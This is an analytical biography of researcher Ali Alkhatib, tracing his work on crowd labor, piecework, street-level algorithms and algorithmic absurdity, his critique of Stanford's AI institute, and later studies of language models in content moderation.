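# Ali Alkhatib: career and writing on algorithms, bureaucracy and power

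## Anthropology, computing and the study of platform work, to 2018

Ali Alkhatib is an American researcher, trained in anthropology and computer science, who studies how automated systems exercise power over people. In Offscreen's profile *Ali Alkhatib*, he describes himself as "an anthropologist shouting at engineers". His best-known work is a theory of "street-level algorithms", which treats software that makes decisions about people as a counterpart to the police officers and teachers who apply policies face to face. The paper presenting it won a best paper award in 2019 at CHI, the leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. Alkhatib started out proposing better-designed systems and, over about a decade, came to defend destroying some of them.

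Alkhatib earned two bachelor's degrees at the University of California, Irvine, in 2014. He then became a doctoral student in Stanford University's human-computer interaction group and was still one in early 2019. In 2020 he moved to the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE) as a research fellow, and he later served as its interim director. Since 2022 he has written independently.

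### An anthropologist in a computing field

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how designers should build them. Much of it is engineering, in which researchers build a prototype, have people use it, and measure speed, errors or preference. Anthropologists usually spend a long time among the people they study, joining in their activities (a method called participant observation) and trying to learn which distinctions matter to them before deciding what to build or measure. They also treat their own presence as part of the evidence. Alkhatib has a political reason for bringing this approach into computing. If a "technical" problem is fundamentally a relationship between people, then engineers are not the only ones entitled to discuss it.

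Alkhatib earned a BA in anthropology and a BS in informatics at Irvine, specializing in HCI within the informatics degree. He wrote his honors thesis on the Quantified Self, the practice of tracking one's own life in data. His supervisor was Tom Boellstorff, an anthropologist known for fieldwork in the virtual world Second Life. Alkhatib's slides from the research, titled *Quantified Self*, include genetics, fitness, sleep, nutrition, money and cognition in the subject. He combined interviews and content analysis with participant observation, for which he used a fitness wristband, a networked scale, a consumer genetic test and apps that logged his spending, music and runs.

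The slides give the findings only as headings, so little can be concluded from them. "Obvious insights" suggests that people often already knew what their data showed, and "analysis vs. capture" suggests that they collected more data than they examined. He first calls the culture private and digital, then corrects this to private and public, digital and analog. His inclusion of censuses in the historical background anticipates the later work, as does his ending on data rights and a "Quantified Other", the comparison of one person's data with other people's. The people in this study had chosen to measure themselves, whereas those in the labor studies that followed were measured by others.

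### The status of the doctorate

Alkhatib's adviser at Stanford was Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist whose earlier systems included Soylent, a word processor that sent editing jobs to paid online workers. It is unclear whether Alkhatib finished the doctorate, but the evidence suggests he did not. Thomas, the founding director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE), wrote in *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows* (2020) that Alkhatib had studied at Stanford "for a few years while pursuing a PhD", and he describes those years in much the same way. CADE's staff page from when he ran the center listed no degrees other than his two from Irvine.

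The contrary evidence is a single line. In a list of past fellows on the University of San Francisco's page *Center for AI & Data Ethics*, the university prints "PhD Stanford University, 2022" after his name. The years in that list do not seem to be graduation years, though. The university gives 2021 for Razvan Amironesei's doctorate and for Nana Young's master's degree, and both fellows already held those degrees when Thomas introduced them in June 2020. My best reading would be

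 that they mark the end of each fellowship. Bernstein names ten former doctoral students on his Stanford page, and Alkhatib is not among them. Web searches turn up no Stanford dissertation under his name either. An adviser's page can be incomplete, and some dissertations are hard to find online, so none of this proves that he left without the degree. Only Stanford or Alkhatib could settle it. What the evidence does support is that he did doctoral study there.

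### Dynamo and the trouble with acting together

Alkhatib's first major publication from Stanford was *We Are Dynamo* (2015), written with Salehi, Irani and others. It concerned Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where "requesters" pay workers small amounts for short tasks, such as filling in a survey. Requesters can refuse to pay for finished work, and the workers, who call themselves Turkers, have little recourse. *We Are Dynamo* examined why Turkers so rarely managed to act together, even though they already talked constantly on their own forums. Alkhatib was the fourth of seven authors, so the argument is only partly his. Two of the others, Kristy Milland and a writer who goes by Clickhappier, came from the Turker community.

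The team spent more than a year reading forums, posting surveys on Mechanical Turk, and talking with over 100 workers by email, chat and private message. In *online labor markets and the failure to compete*, a blog post he wrote after the team submitted the paper, Alkhatib recalls that the researchers blamed low pay partly on one requester whose cheap tasks were setting a norm for everyone else. They first proposed a protest in which Turkers would deliberately and systematically do bad work so that a requester could use none of it. The Turkers hated the plan. "Eventually, we realized that we didn't know anything," he writes, and the team decided to let workers choose their own actions.

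They built a website for this called Dynamo. Workers feared that Amazon would suspend agitators' accounts, so the site had to confirm that newcomers were Turkers without identifying them. It posted a task on Mechanical Turk, open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks, that gave each worker a one-time registration code. Each member then picked a randomly generated name such as "excited_iguana". Anyone could pitch an idea in 140 characters. Once an idea had 25 votes in favor, and more for than against, it became a campaign with its own discussion threads and shared documents.

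In six months, 470 Turkers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The first produced ethical guidelines for academics who use Mechanical Turk, after a researcher had planted fabricated data in Turkopticon, a site where workers rate requesters. The guidelines drew signatures from 171 Turkers and 45 researchers. The second was a series of public letters to Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, meant to show that Turkers were "actual human beings". The letters were covered in The Guardian and elsewhere. Both campaigns were achievements, but neither could force requesters to pay more.

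Both also came close to collapse, and Salehi and colleagues give most of their attention to why. They describe two ways to fail:

- **Stalling** is a loss of momentum. The guidelines sat half-finished for weeks until one Turker spent twenty hours completing a draft.
- **Friction** is criticism that halts an effort without offering it another direction. One worker, for instance, feared that the letters would attract legislators and put the whole market at risk.

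People who fear a quarrel do nothing, so the effort stalls. Somebody then makes a decision to get it moving, and that decision starts a quarrel. For example, when the team suggested cutting a disputed section of the guidelines, the section's author objected. Dissenters couldn't simply walk away, because Amazon's response to a campaign would affect them too.

The researchers kept the campaigns going by setting deadlines for debates, making changes that anyone could ask them to undo, pointing to successes within reach, and restating angry complaints as proposals that people could accept or reject. They call this the "labor of action" and argue that no one could have written it into the software, because it depended on knowing the people involved and having their trust. The argument is persuasive, but the researchers studied only two campaigns, both of which they were helping to organize, so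 it is hard to say what would have happened without them. The letter campaign had produced six letters after weeks of discussion when researchers who knew journalists stepped in, and most workers trying to organize do not have that kind of help.

### Piecework as a guide to the gig economy

Most of the Turkers in the Dynamo study thought a union impractical for work like theirs, but earlier workers who were also paid by the task had built powerful unions. Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi wrote about that history in *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (2017), which received an honorable mention at CHI. Margaret Levi is a political scientist who has written on labor unions.

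Piecework is payment for output rather than for time. Alkhatib and colleagues group crowd work (short information tasks done online) with gig work (one-off jobs such as driving) as "on-demand work", and they contend that it is piecework in a new setting. Others had made the comparison in passing, but Alkhatib and colleagues use it to make predictions. For each question about on-demand work, they find out what happened to piecework, identify the mechanism that produced that outcome, and ask whether computers have removed that mechanism before making a prediction. In the slides for their conference talk, they call the method "comparative historical analysis".

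One of three questions Alkhatib and his co-authors asked about the history of piecework was how complex on-demand work can become. In the 19th century the astronomer George Airy had boys with basic algebra compute navigation tables. He split the mathematics into simple steps, gave each calculation to two of them, and had a third person compare the answers. The complexity lay in the process, and no single worker needed to understand the whole. But piecework spread only to jobs that a manager could measure, price and check quickly. Software has loosened part of this limit, since a driver with a navigation app no longer needs to have memorized London. As of 2017, it had helped much less with judging work whose quality is a matter of taste, such as a logo. They therefore expected on-demand work to spread to many more kinds of task without becoming far more complex than piecework had been.

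The authors also asked how finely employers could divide work, and they identified four historical stages. Managers first divided expert work so that amateurs could do it, then divided the work of experts such as railway engineers. Next they timed and optimized the pieces, under Frederick Taylor's "scientific management". Finally, in the Second World War, factories short of skilled men trained women for single tasks. On-demand work had been through three of these stages by 2017, and the authors predicted the fourth, in which workers would be trained for narrow expert tasks. They also thought that human attention, rather than measurement, now limited how finely work could be divided. Platforms can log every click, whereas Taylor's followers had stopwatches, but dividing a task further is wasteful when workers take longer to understand it than to do it.

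The last question was what the work would be like for workers. Early advocates promised independence and expected people paid by results to drive themselves. Workers instead learned to slow down to fool the experts who timed them, and relations with managers soured. In 1888 the "match-girls" of London, teenage women who made matches, went on strike after management docked a worker's pay, and their victory helped start a wave of union organizing. Alkhatib and colleagues expected collective action online to remain weak until workers had platforms for coordinating it, a need Dynamo had tried to meet. Factory strikers could block the gate and talk to anyone trying to pass, but Turkers have no gate to block and no way to reach everyone else on the platform, so a strike is almost impossible to enforce.

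The comparison with piecework also fits least well here. A pieceworker had a foreman who knew her and could use discretion, but software now does much of the foreman's job, and requesters identify workers by a string of letters and numbers. A Turker may work for a dozen requesters in a day, while a pieceworker who lost her job might have had to move to another town. Alkhatib and his co-authors acknowledge such differences and warn that they cannot have foreseen them all. Hardly any outcome could contradict their broadest forecast, that on-demand work will turn out well for some countries and groups and badly for others. Their narrower predictions are more useful because they involve specific mechanisms, and someone can check whether these still operate.

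The history also leaves out the role of law in the decline of piecework in the United States and Europe after the war. The authors cite better incentive schemes, the movement of factories abroad and the difficulty of judging quality. But in the American garment industry, labor reformers had largely won the abolition of piecework done at home soon after the New Deal. Readers who want to know how gig work might change would want that part of the history too, since it concerns what governments did rather than what managers found efficient.

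Even so, the paper set the pattern for what Alkhatib wrote next. He takes a technology that its makers present as new, finds the older social institution it resembles, and uses what scholars know about that institution to explain the technology's failures. Only traces of this method appear in the Quantified Self slides, which mention censuses, and in *We Are Dynamo*, which borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea of a "public" that forms around a shared problem. The whole argument of the piecework paper depends on it, and in 2019 he applied it to algorithms and street-level bureaucrats.

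### Designing a market for workers

Alkhatib still meant his analysis to improve design. In *online labor markets and the failure to compete* he had already announced that his next project would be a labor market in which workers set their own rules, including a minimum wage. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's project *Collective Action and Governance in an Online Piecework Economy*, which lists the piecework paper among its publications, was similarly meant to start with fieldwork with data-entry workers, domestic workers and drivers, and then launch a platform that gig workers would govern together.

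For *Laying the Groundwork for a Worker-Centric Peer Economy* (2018), Alkhatib, Cranshaw and Monroy-Hernández did more than three months of fieldwork with five labor organizations, from national unions to a local group that found jobs for house cleaners. For several weeks they answered the phones and helped assign workers to jobs. They arrived with the idea of a worker-owned cooperative and were surprised when some of the worker-led organizations resisted it. They then sketched designs, took them to meetings and revised them in response to workers' objections.

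Two of the seven topics in their advice to designers, feedback and the assignment of jobs, show what the fieldwork added. Uber and Lyft drivers told them they lived in fear that their average rating might fall below a threshold they did not know. The house cleaners' group intercepted customers' reviews, rewrote them as practical suggestions, and sometimes read praise and criticism aloud to everyone with the names removed. Union members first agreed that seniority should decide who got the next job, until younger members argued for whoever had waited longest that day or was much closer. The cleaners drew names from a jug each morning, and anyone who made the coffee or swept the floor went to the front of the line the next day.

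Alkhatib and colleagues conclude from cases like these that people should negotiate the order of work and technology should enforce it. The rule is attractive, and the jug shows that it can work among people who all know each other. But it depends on an owner who is willing to let workers negotiate. The organizations that helped shape these designs were unions and worker groups, which had much more reason than Uber to agree to this.

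## Street-level algorithms and the dispute over Stanford's AI institute, 2019

A system had judged both the drivers who feared an unseen rating threshold and the Turkers who lost pay for honest work, and neither group had anyone to argue with. In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) tried to explain why such judgments so often seem senseless. As in the piecework paper, they looked for an older institution that had faced the same difficulty. They illustrated their theory with cases that other people had documented and ran no experiment, so the cases can make the theory plausible but can't show how often it holds.

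### Revising a rule before or after the decision

They chose the street-level bureaucracy. The political scientist Michael Lipsky introduced the term in a 1969 working paper and later wrote a book about it. Lipsky argued that much of the real power over policy lay with the police officers, teachers and judges who carry it out, while his colleagues had mostly studied the elected officials who write it. If the police never ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the effective limit is slightly higher than the posted one. A teacher who waives a prerequisite for anyone who asks has removed it for students who tend to ask. Women ask for exceptions less often, so the teacher may also have unintentionally created a bias.

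Lipsky's officials use discretion, sometimes departing from the letter of a rule to serve its purpose. Alkhatib and Bernstein think officials can do this only because they are reflexive. An official who meets an unusual case can notice that it is unusual, consider the rule's purpose and the consequences of a ruling, and reinterpret the rule before deciding. The new interpretation then carries over to the next case.

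Alkhatib and Bernstein define a street-level algorithm as a system that deals with people directly and makes decisions about them, filling the gaps in a policy as it does so. Examples include fraud filters at credit card companies and bots that undo edits on Wikipedia. Many of these systems learn a "decision boundary" from past examples, such as a line between acceptable and unacceptable posts. When a new case arrives, the software checks which side of the line it falls on, and it may report high confidence even if its training data held nothing similar. The line moves only if somebody later complains and engineers retrain the system. An official can get the first odd case right, but an algorithm has to get it wrong and be corrected before it can get the next one right. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this a "loop-and-a-half delay". More data doesn't remove it, because somebody always has to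 be the first case of a new kind.

Their clearest example comes from Facebook. In 2008 mothers protested when the company took action against their breastfeeding photos under its ban on nudity. Facebook made an exception for breastfeeding, but its moderators then came across photos that the exception didn't clearly cover, such as those where the baby wasn't eating, or where an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. Before ruling, the moderators had to work out what the exception was for and what each answer would commit them to. Facebook later used software to detect nudity. The software removes some of these photos because of patterns in its training data, without anyone having considered whether the exception should apply.

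The comparison overstates how much discretion most human moderators have. According to *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small language model for labeling content, platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion because they want every reviewer to reach the same answer. Reviewers follow exacting written rules and pass some hard cases up to policy teams. Debates like the one about babies and animals happen in those teams, but they can look at only a tiny fraction of all decisions, so for most users the alternative to software was a reviewer following a checklist.

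### YouTube, crowd work and bail

YouTube uses classifiers to decide whether a video is suitable for advertisers, and a video that fails earns its creator no advertising income. These systems labeled videos by transgender people as sexually explicit. Some creators found that a video lost its ads if the title included "transgender" but kept them if they removed the word. The same system approved fake children's cartoons, including one in which a dentist tortured Peppa Pig. Alkhatib and Bernstein compare the classifier to a police officer who must judge a street performer's unfamiliar act on the spot. The classifier relies on past data to judge new videos, and it can make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone corrects it. Together, those decisions amount to a policy of discouraging people from discussing their gender. Creators responded by asking viewers for money through other services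 such as Patreon, much as Lipsky had described people working around officials they no longer trust.

But novelty may only partly explain the error. Transgender people had been talking about their lives on YouTube for years, and research that Alkhatib and Bernstein cite had documented this. A company that cared more about a small group of creators could have caught the error in ordinary testing.

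Their theory fits crowd work better. Requesters on Mechanical Turk often use software to check answers against the most common answer or a "gold standard" prepared in advance. Many tasks have more than one reasonable interpretation, and a worker who chooses a rarer one may lose pay and reputation. A factory foreman could look at an odd piece of work and ask about it. Software that rewards agreement can't distinguish an expert's unusual answer from a careless one, and requesters often commission the work because nobody has the data yet.

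Bail is the weakest of the three cases. American courts use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will return for trial and to recommend how high to set bail. Alkhatib and Bernstein report that such systems recommend against bail for black men disproportionately often, but they cite a 2016 ProPublica investigation of scores that predict reoffending, not return for trial. More importantly, black men are neither rare nor new as defendants in American court records. A model can learn a prejudice against them from the many past decisions in those records, so a theory about unfamiliar cases doesn't explain the bias.

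Their argument about combinations of traits is better. Each added trait makes a combination rarer, so a data set ten times larger might contain only one more person like the defendant. Even a fair, transparent and accountable system will therefore make mistakes about people unlike those in its data. The arithmetic is sound, but they don't identify a defendant whom a bail system misjudged for this reason.

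### Appeals, audits and similar cases

Alkhatib and Bernstein want designers to send uncertain cases to people, but they acknowledge that this is not enough, because algorithms make their worst errors with high confidence. They therefore borrow remedies from public administration. Appeals should go to someone other than the original developers, officials or model, a set procedure should compensate people for lost income, and institutions should explain people's rights in plain language. They also want internal audits and outside review.

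Their most original proposal is to let people argue from similar cases. A classifier can represent each video as a point in an embedding space, a mathematical space where videos it treats as alike lie close together. YouTube could show a creator the videos nearest to hers. If her video was about gender identity and the nearest ones were all sexual, she could say exactly what the system had confused. A judge could check a bail recommendation the same way, although showing other defendants' records would raise privacy problems. Alkhatib and Bernstein concede that such ideas may not work. Even if they did, the creator would have to correct the system's mistake herself, after losing income.

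*Case as Judge* (2026) describes software that uses precedents to classify posts. It retrieves past posts similar to a new one and takes a vote among their labels, so a platform can change its policy by editing the library of cases. Alkhatib and Bernstein instead wanted precedents to help people object.

### Where discretion goes

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledged that their theory offered little guidance on officials who work alongside algorithms. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) addressed that question in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, drawing on the sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier had studied a French state monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they acquired a great deal of unofficial power. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that automation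 similarly moves human discretion to wherever uncertainty about the algorithm persists.

In Los Angeles, for example, software ranked homeless people for housing according to their answers to a survey. Staff disagreed about how to record the answers, and some judged applicants by their attitude, which shows that the discretion left to people can be as arbitrary as the software. In criminal courts, it is unclear what a risk score means, so judges keep the power to ignore it. On Mechanical Turk, workers have to work out which answers requesters will accept, and they trade advice about it. This is a useful correction to the original theory because investigators can use it to decide where to look when a supposedly automatic system treats people badly.

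Researchers who study public services adopted the concept quickly. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, used it to define which algorithms to examine during two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency. They found that caseworkers did extra, unplanned work to repair the disruption faulty tools caused. One simple tool led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it.

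Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, were more doubtful. They held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, some from job centers, and asked them to vote on four decisions about a fictional unemployed woman. Nine would let an algorithm decide whether to request her medical records, 14 would let it advise, and nobody rejected it entirely. The decision looked less simple in later interviews, because a request at the wrong moment can seem like distrust and spoil the relationship. One caseworker had registered a woman who misused cannabis as on sick leave so that she could begin treatment, although her drug use was not in itself grounds for suspending the usual requirements. This is the kind of discretion Lipsky had in mind. But caseworkers also relied on colleagues' notes and doctors' reports, so the theory's picture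 of an official deciding alone is a simplification.

Flügge and colleagues mainly doubt that the theory applies to private companies. Public agencies have legal duties of equal treatment and answer to voters, while YouTube does not, so they would keep the theory for public services and develop another for platforms. That would remove two of Alkhatib and Bernstein's three cases. The objection seems stronger against the pair's proposed remedies than against their account of the problem. A government's classifier could misread an unfamiliar video just as a company's can, but appeals and audits work in government partly because courts and legislatures can require them. Alkhatib and Bernstein do not explain who would require YouTube to provide them.

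### Judges also discriminate

A more basic objection is that officials use their discretion to discriminate. Alkhatib and Bernstein agree, and they mention insurance guidelines that marked racially integrated neighborhoods as unsafe and a Boston police force that took bribes. They treat this as a limit on their analogy, but it matters much more than that in the bail debate. One study they cite, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, estimated that algorithmic predictions could reduce jailing by 40% with no change in crime. If the estimate is roughly right, judges who considered each defendant individually were jailing many people without reducing crime.

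The estimate doesn't contradict the findings of racial bias in risk scores, since a system can jail fewer people overall and still make more of its mistakes about black defendants. It also doesn't show what happens once a court buys the software. The sociologist Angèle Christin, whose fieldwork Pääkkönen and colleagues draw on, found judges ignoring and manipulating the scores. But the estimate does undermine any general preference for the reflexive official. Reflexivity allows a judge to do justice in an unusual case, but most cases are ordinary, and in those a judge's freedom to reconsider the rule can lead to prejudiced decisions as easily as merciful ones.

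### Models that reason about a written policy

Alkhatib and Bernstein stated when their theory would need revising. They assumed that algorithms learn only from feedback or retraining, and wrote that software might one day take over an official's role if it could reflect on an unusual case and the implications of a decision before making that decision.

Software of roughly this kind now exists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a moderation model that takes a written policy and a post, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labeled examples. With the newer model, a platform can change a rule by editing the text of the policy.

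The measured results are respectable but well short of reliable. In one test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a model scored a point only if it applied several policies to a text and got all of them right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI built it. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model's written reasoning sometimes misstates the policy. But these scores measure agreement with labels that people chose. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) points out that rules often allow more than one defensible decision, so some disagreements are not errors.

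Newer general models have also done well against a moderation system in actual use. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several of them the policy of the social network Bluesky and 1,000 random posts. The best, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines the share of offending posts a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. It wrongly flagged no posts but caught only 12% of the offending ones, while Gemini caught 67% but was wrong in nearly half of its flags. Only about 27 of the posts broke the rules, so the exact figures deserve little weight. When one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it, as two officials with the same rulebook might.

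The contrast that Alkhatib and Bernstein drew in 2019 therefore no longer holds for all algorithms. Some can now work out what a rule means for a particular case before deciding it. It is much less certain that they do this well for marginal cases, which are the ones the theory is about. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs, some of which used the words in the friendly or proud sense that the targeted communities have given them. None of the systems reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. When the models were given explicit definitions, their justifications changed more than their decisions, which is close to the opposite of reflexivity. But Chance and Chang tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which don't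 reason at length before answering, so newer ones may do better.

According to *The Gray Area* (2026), human moderators disagree on about one in seven moderation cases on Reddit, and language models perform poorly on those, especially when the moderators had needed to deliberate. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), who cite the theory, gave ten models the files of simulated public services and only vague instructions. The models read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more active, working on a pending problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote something that contradicted the records. Most of the models tested were small or a year old, so the study is better evidence of how to test machine discretion than of what the best systems can do with it.

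Part of the original contrast also remains, however skilled the models are. An official's ruling on one odd photo shapes the next ruling, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard starts each case from the policy text, and its developers decide whether to revise that text. A platform could store rulings as precedents, but someone would still have to choose which ones to keep. Cost also limits the use of reasoning models. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what its own reasoning system will examine in areas such as biology and self-harm, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a quick mode that serves as a first filter. Many posts probably still go through only the kind of classifier that Alkhatib and Bernstein described.

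Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that even with better reasoning, a model could not take responsibility for a decision, and a community that handed over its hard cases would lose the arguments through which its members work out their norms. They conclude that models should only assist human moderators.

### The quarrel with Stanford's institute

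In March 2019, two months before the CHI conference, Stanford launched its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). James Landay, a professor in Alkhatib's research group, wrote a post to mark the launch, about the roles AI could play in society. It opened by describing an office that detects when a worker is slouching and tired and adjusts the surroundings to keep them alert. Alkhatib, still a doctoral student, responded with an essay on his website.

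He asked who would control the office. An employer could tune the lights to suppress workers' melatonin, work them to exhaustion and then send them home. Software could read their eye movements for signs of psychopathy and decide their careers. Alkhatib argued that Landay's picture might appeal to someone whose job had never involved much surveillance, but would threaten delivery workers who already had to urinate in bottles to keep up. He also objected to Landay's account of Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of the mouse, hyperlinks and video conferencing, because it omitted the Defense Department's funding of the institute where Engelbart worked.

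Most of the essay is about anthropology's record. In the 1940s, Alkhatib wrote, government-sponsored anthropologists tended to take colonial rule for granted, and their studies helped authorities govern through local leaders. During the Second World War, American anthropologists wrote classified accounts of Japanese and other cultures for use against them. Most thought this was justified in a war against Nazism. They kept their optimism and their government connections into the Cold War, and took more than a decade to see that covert action and coups were a different matter. Alkhatib thought computer scientists were repeating the mistake, with technology companies as the main sponsors. The history is good evidence that money and prestige can dull a field's judgment, so the essay works as a warning, but the history could not show that HAI, then a few weeks old at most, had harmed anyone.

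His central claim was that the institute was AI-centered, despite its name. Human-centered design starts with people and a problem, then looks for whatever solution fits. An institute that starts with AI, he argued, will always find reasons for more AI. That doesn't necessarily follow, since people who study a technology can conclude that nobody should use it for some purpose. But how likely they are to do so depends on who leads and pays them, and Alkhatib's three demands dealt mainly with that. He wanted HAI to ask any marginalized people who had declined to take part why they had done so, and listen; to reconsider leaders with a vested interest in the spread of AI; and to refuse, and return, money from organizations whose existence depends on deploying more AI.

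Alkhatib argued that an institute could not presuppose the need for AI and still call itself human-centered, though he added that he did not want to exclude AI from people's lives or from society. He wrote that the worst outcome would be for HAI to succeed and absorb money and influence that belonged to genuinely human-centered projects, so he advised outsiders to deny it authority on the ethics of AI until it made a credible effort to represent them.

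Neither Landay nor the institute seems to have replied publicly. On its *About* page, Stanford HAI now says that its mission is to advance humanity "through AI and data science" and that AI should augment people rather than replace them. It piloted an ethics and society review for research grants in 2021. The following year it opened a corporate affiliate program with the consulting firm Accenture, which is hard to reconcile with Alkhatib's demand about money. Landay became the institute's director in 2026.

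## The University of San Francisco and the theory of algorithmic absurdity, 2020 to 2022

By the middle of 2020 Alkhatib had moved to the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE), which was founded to address the misuse of data and was much smaller than the center he had criticized at Stanford. Rachel Thomas, a mathematician who co-founded the online teaching group fast.ai, launched CADE in August 2019 within the university's Data Institute. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of Craigslist's founder, gave $750,000 for the first year (University of San Francisco, 2019) and another $500,000 the next summer (University of San Francisco, *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Renews Support for Center for Applied Data Ethics*, 2020).

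Craigslist is a classified-ads site that doesn't depend on the spread of AI, so CADE's main donor would have passed the test Alkhatib had set for Stanford's funders. The center still worked with the technology industry. Its first-year projects included one with Airbnb, as well as one with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

CADE ran public seminars, a policy workshop and evening courses. In *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, Thomas (2019) ruled out writing another set of AI ethics principles. She offered year-long research fellowships for work with "a direct, practical impact", with access to the Data Institute's courses and community. Thomas (2019) explained in *Concerned about the impacts of data misuse?* that the fellowships were full-time and open to any discipline, including law and history. Alkhatib had already spoken at one of the center's first seminars that fall,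 on using the social sciences to understand problems in technology.

His fellowship began in January or June 2020. In mid-June Thomas announced that one of the three fellows had started in January and the other two were starting that month, but she didn't say who had started when. He became interim director after January 2021, when Thomas still held the post. The Center for Applied Data Ethics called him "Director" on its staff page, while he and Offscreen use "interim director". He probably left in 2022, the year beside his name in the University of San Francisco's list of past fellows. Little seems to be on record about what he did while running the center.

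As a fellow, Alkhatib published an article on digital contact tracing in the magazine *Interactions* in 2020. In a post called "Between Philosophy and Experience", which Thomas quotes, he described a split in AI ethics over where people "draw authority from". Some rely on disciplines that value distance and general maxims, such as utilitarianism. Others rely on people's "messy, sometimes inexplicable" experiences and reflection on them. This is a little unfair to philosophers, who argue from experience too. People's experiences also conflict, so somebody still needs a way to decide between them. The question of whose knowledge counts became central to his next paper.

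### From the forest to the data set

Alkhatib wrote *To Live in Their Utopia* alone, with guidance from Thomas and the other two fellows, and presented it at CHI in 2021. In a blog post that January, he wrote that the 2019 theory of street-level algorithms explained why software makes the wrong decision when it faces an unusual case. The new paper, he said, addressed why AI systems end up in those situations in the first place, a question he had not had a good answer to before.

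He found one in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist and anthropologist James Scott asked why large plans to improve human life so often fail. Scott opens with the "scientific forestry" of 18th-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so they described each forest by how much wood it would yield. This left out nearly everything else, including the plants that peasants used for fodder, fuel and medicine. Foresters then cleared the mixed woods and planted Norway spruce in an evenly spaced grid (Alexander 2017, *Book Review*), so the new forest looked like the officials' tables. The first crop often did well, partly because it lived off soil the old forest had built up, but yields fell sharply in the second generation.

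VentureBeat's report on Alkhatib's paper attributed the scheme to timber companies in the 1800s. Scott describes it as a project of states, which matters to the analogy because a state could make peasants live with the result.

Scott compares such official pictures to abridged maps. Any map leaves things out, and a tax collector may need to know only who owns which field. But officials with the power to act on the map can remake the land to match it. If a village shares a field under complicated customs and the tax register has room for only one owner, the law will eventually recognize one owner, and the customs left out of the register will start to disappear from the village.

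Alkhatib argues that machine learning can work in the same way. Designers choose what to record about people and what to predict. Training then produces a model that accounts for each outcome using only the other data. The result is a simplified world in which everything is "clear and calculable". The harm starts when an institution uses the model to decide who gets a loan or a job, and people have to live as though the simplified world were the real one. Alkhatib describes this as a change from "making sense of the world" to "making the world make sense".

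His example is a system whose designers ignored transgender identity. It in effect requires trans people to give up something they cannot give up, a requirement most other people never notice. The designer Sasha Costanza-Chock described a case from American airports in *Design Justice* (2020). An officer operating a body scanner pressed a button for male or female, and the machine compared the traveler with a standard body of that sex. For Costanza-Chock, who is trans, either button was likely to mark part of the body as suspicious and lead to a search, even when the scanner worked exactly as its designers intended.

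The people who build these systems may not see the problem. People whose own lives fit the categories tend to think that what the categories leave out is unimportant, a tendency the data scientists Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein call "privilege hazard."

### Power and absurdity

Scott explains how a simplified picture can reshape the world. To explain why a bad picture often isn't resisted and corrected, Alkhatib turned to the anthropologist David Graeber's book *The Utopia of Rules* (2015), the source of "utopia" in the paper's title. Graeber thought bureaucracies were utopian because they set an ideal that real people cannot meet, and then blame the people. He also argued that power makes it unnecessary to understand others, as when a master knows very little about a servant who has to study the master's moods.

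Alkhatib applies this to any institution that relies on a model. A bureaucracy that makes foolish demands must correct itself or lose people, unless they have no way to leave. In that case it can keep making those demands while its picture of the world drifts further from their lives. Absurdity follows when the system denies the people it mistreats "the status to lodge complaints", let alone the power to repair or escape it. Removing bias from the data before launch will not prevent this, because the drift happens afterward.

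If YouTube, for example, retrained its classifier after creators had taken "transgender" out of their titles, its training data would include fewer ordinary videos with the word, and the classifier might treat the word as even more suspicious. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Alkhatib did not test this prediction. Like the 2019 paper, this one bases its argument on other scholars' work.

The third main source is *Race After Technology* (2019) by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Alkhatib gives it less space than Scott and Graeber but considers it just as central. Benjamin drew on the anthropologist John Jackson, who had questioned his discipline's ideal of "thick description", an account rich enough to capture what an action means to the people involved. Jackson preferred "thin description", in which observers admit how much they will never know. Benjamin extended the point to technologists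 who believe that enough data will let them know people completely. For Alkhatib, this means the problem can't be fixed by collecting more data until the map is complete. It also gives people a reason to object when an institution they distrust tries to map them in more detail.

The new theory explains bail decisions much better than the 2019 paper did, because it doesn't require defendants to be unfamiliar to the model. A model may have thousands of records about a group and still lack the history that produced them. A defendant in jail also has almost no way to leave the system.

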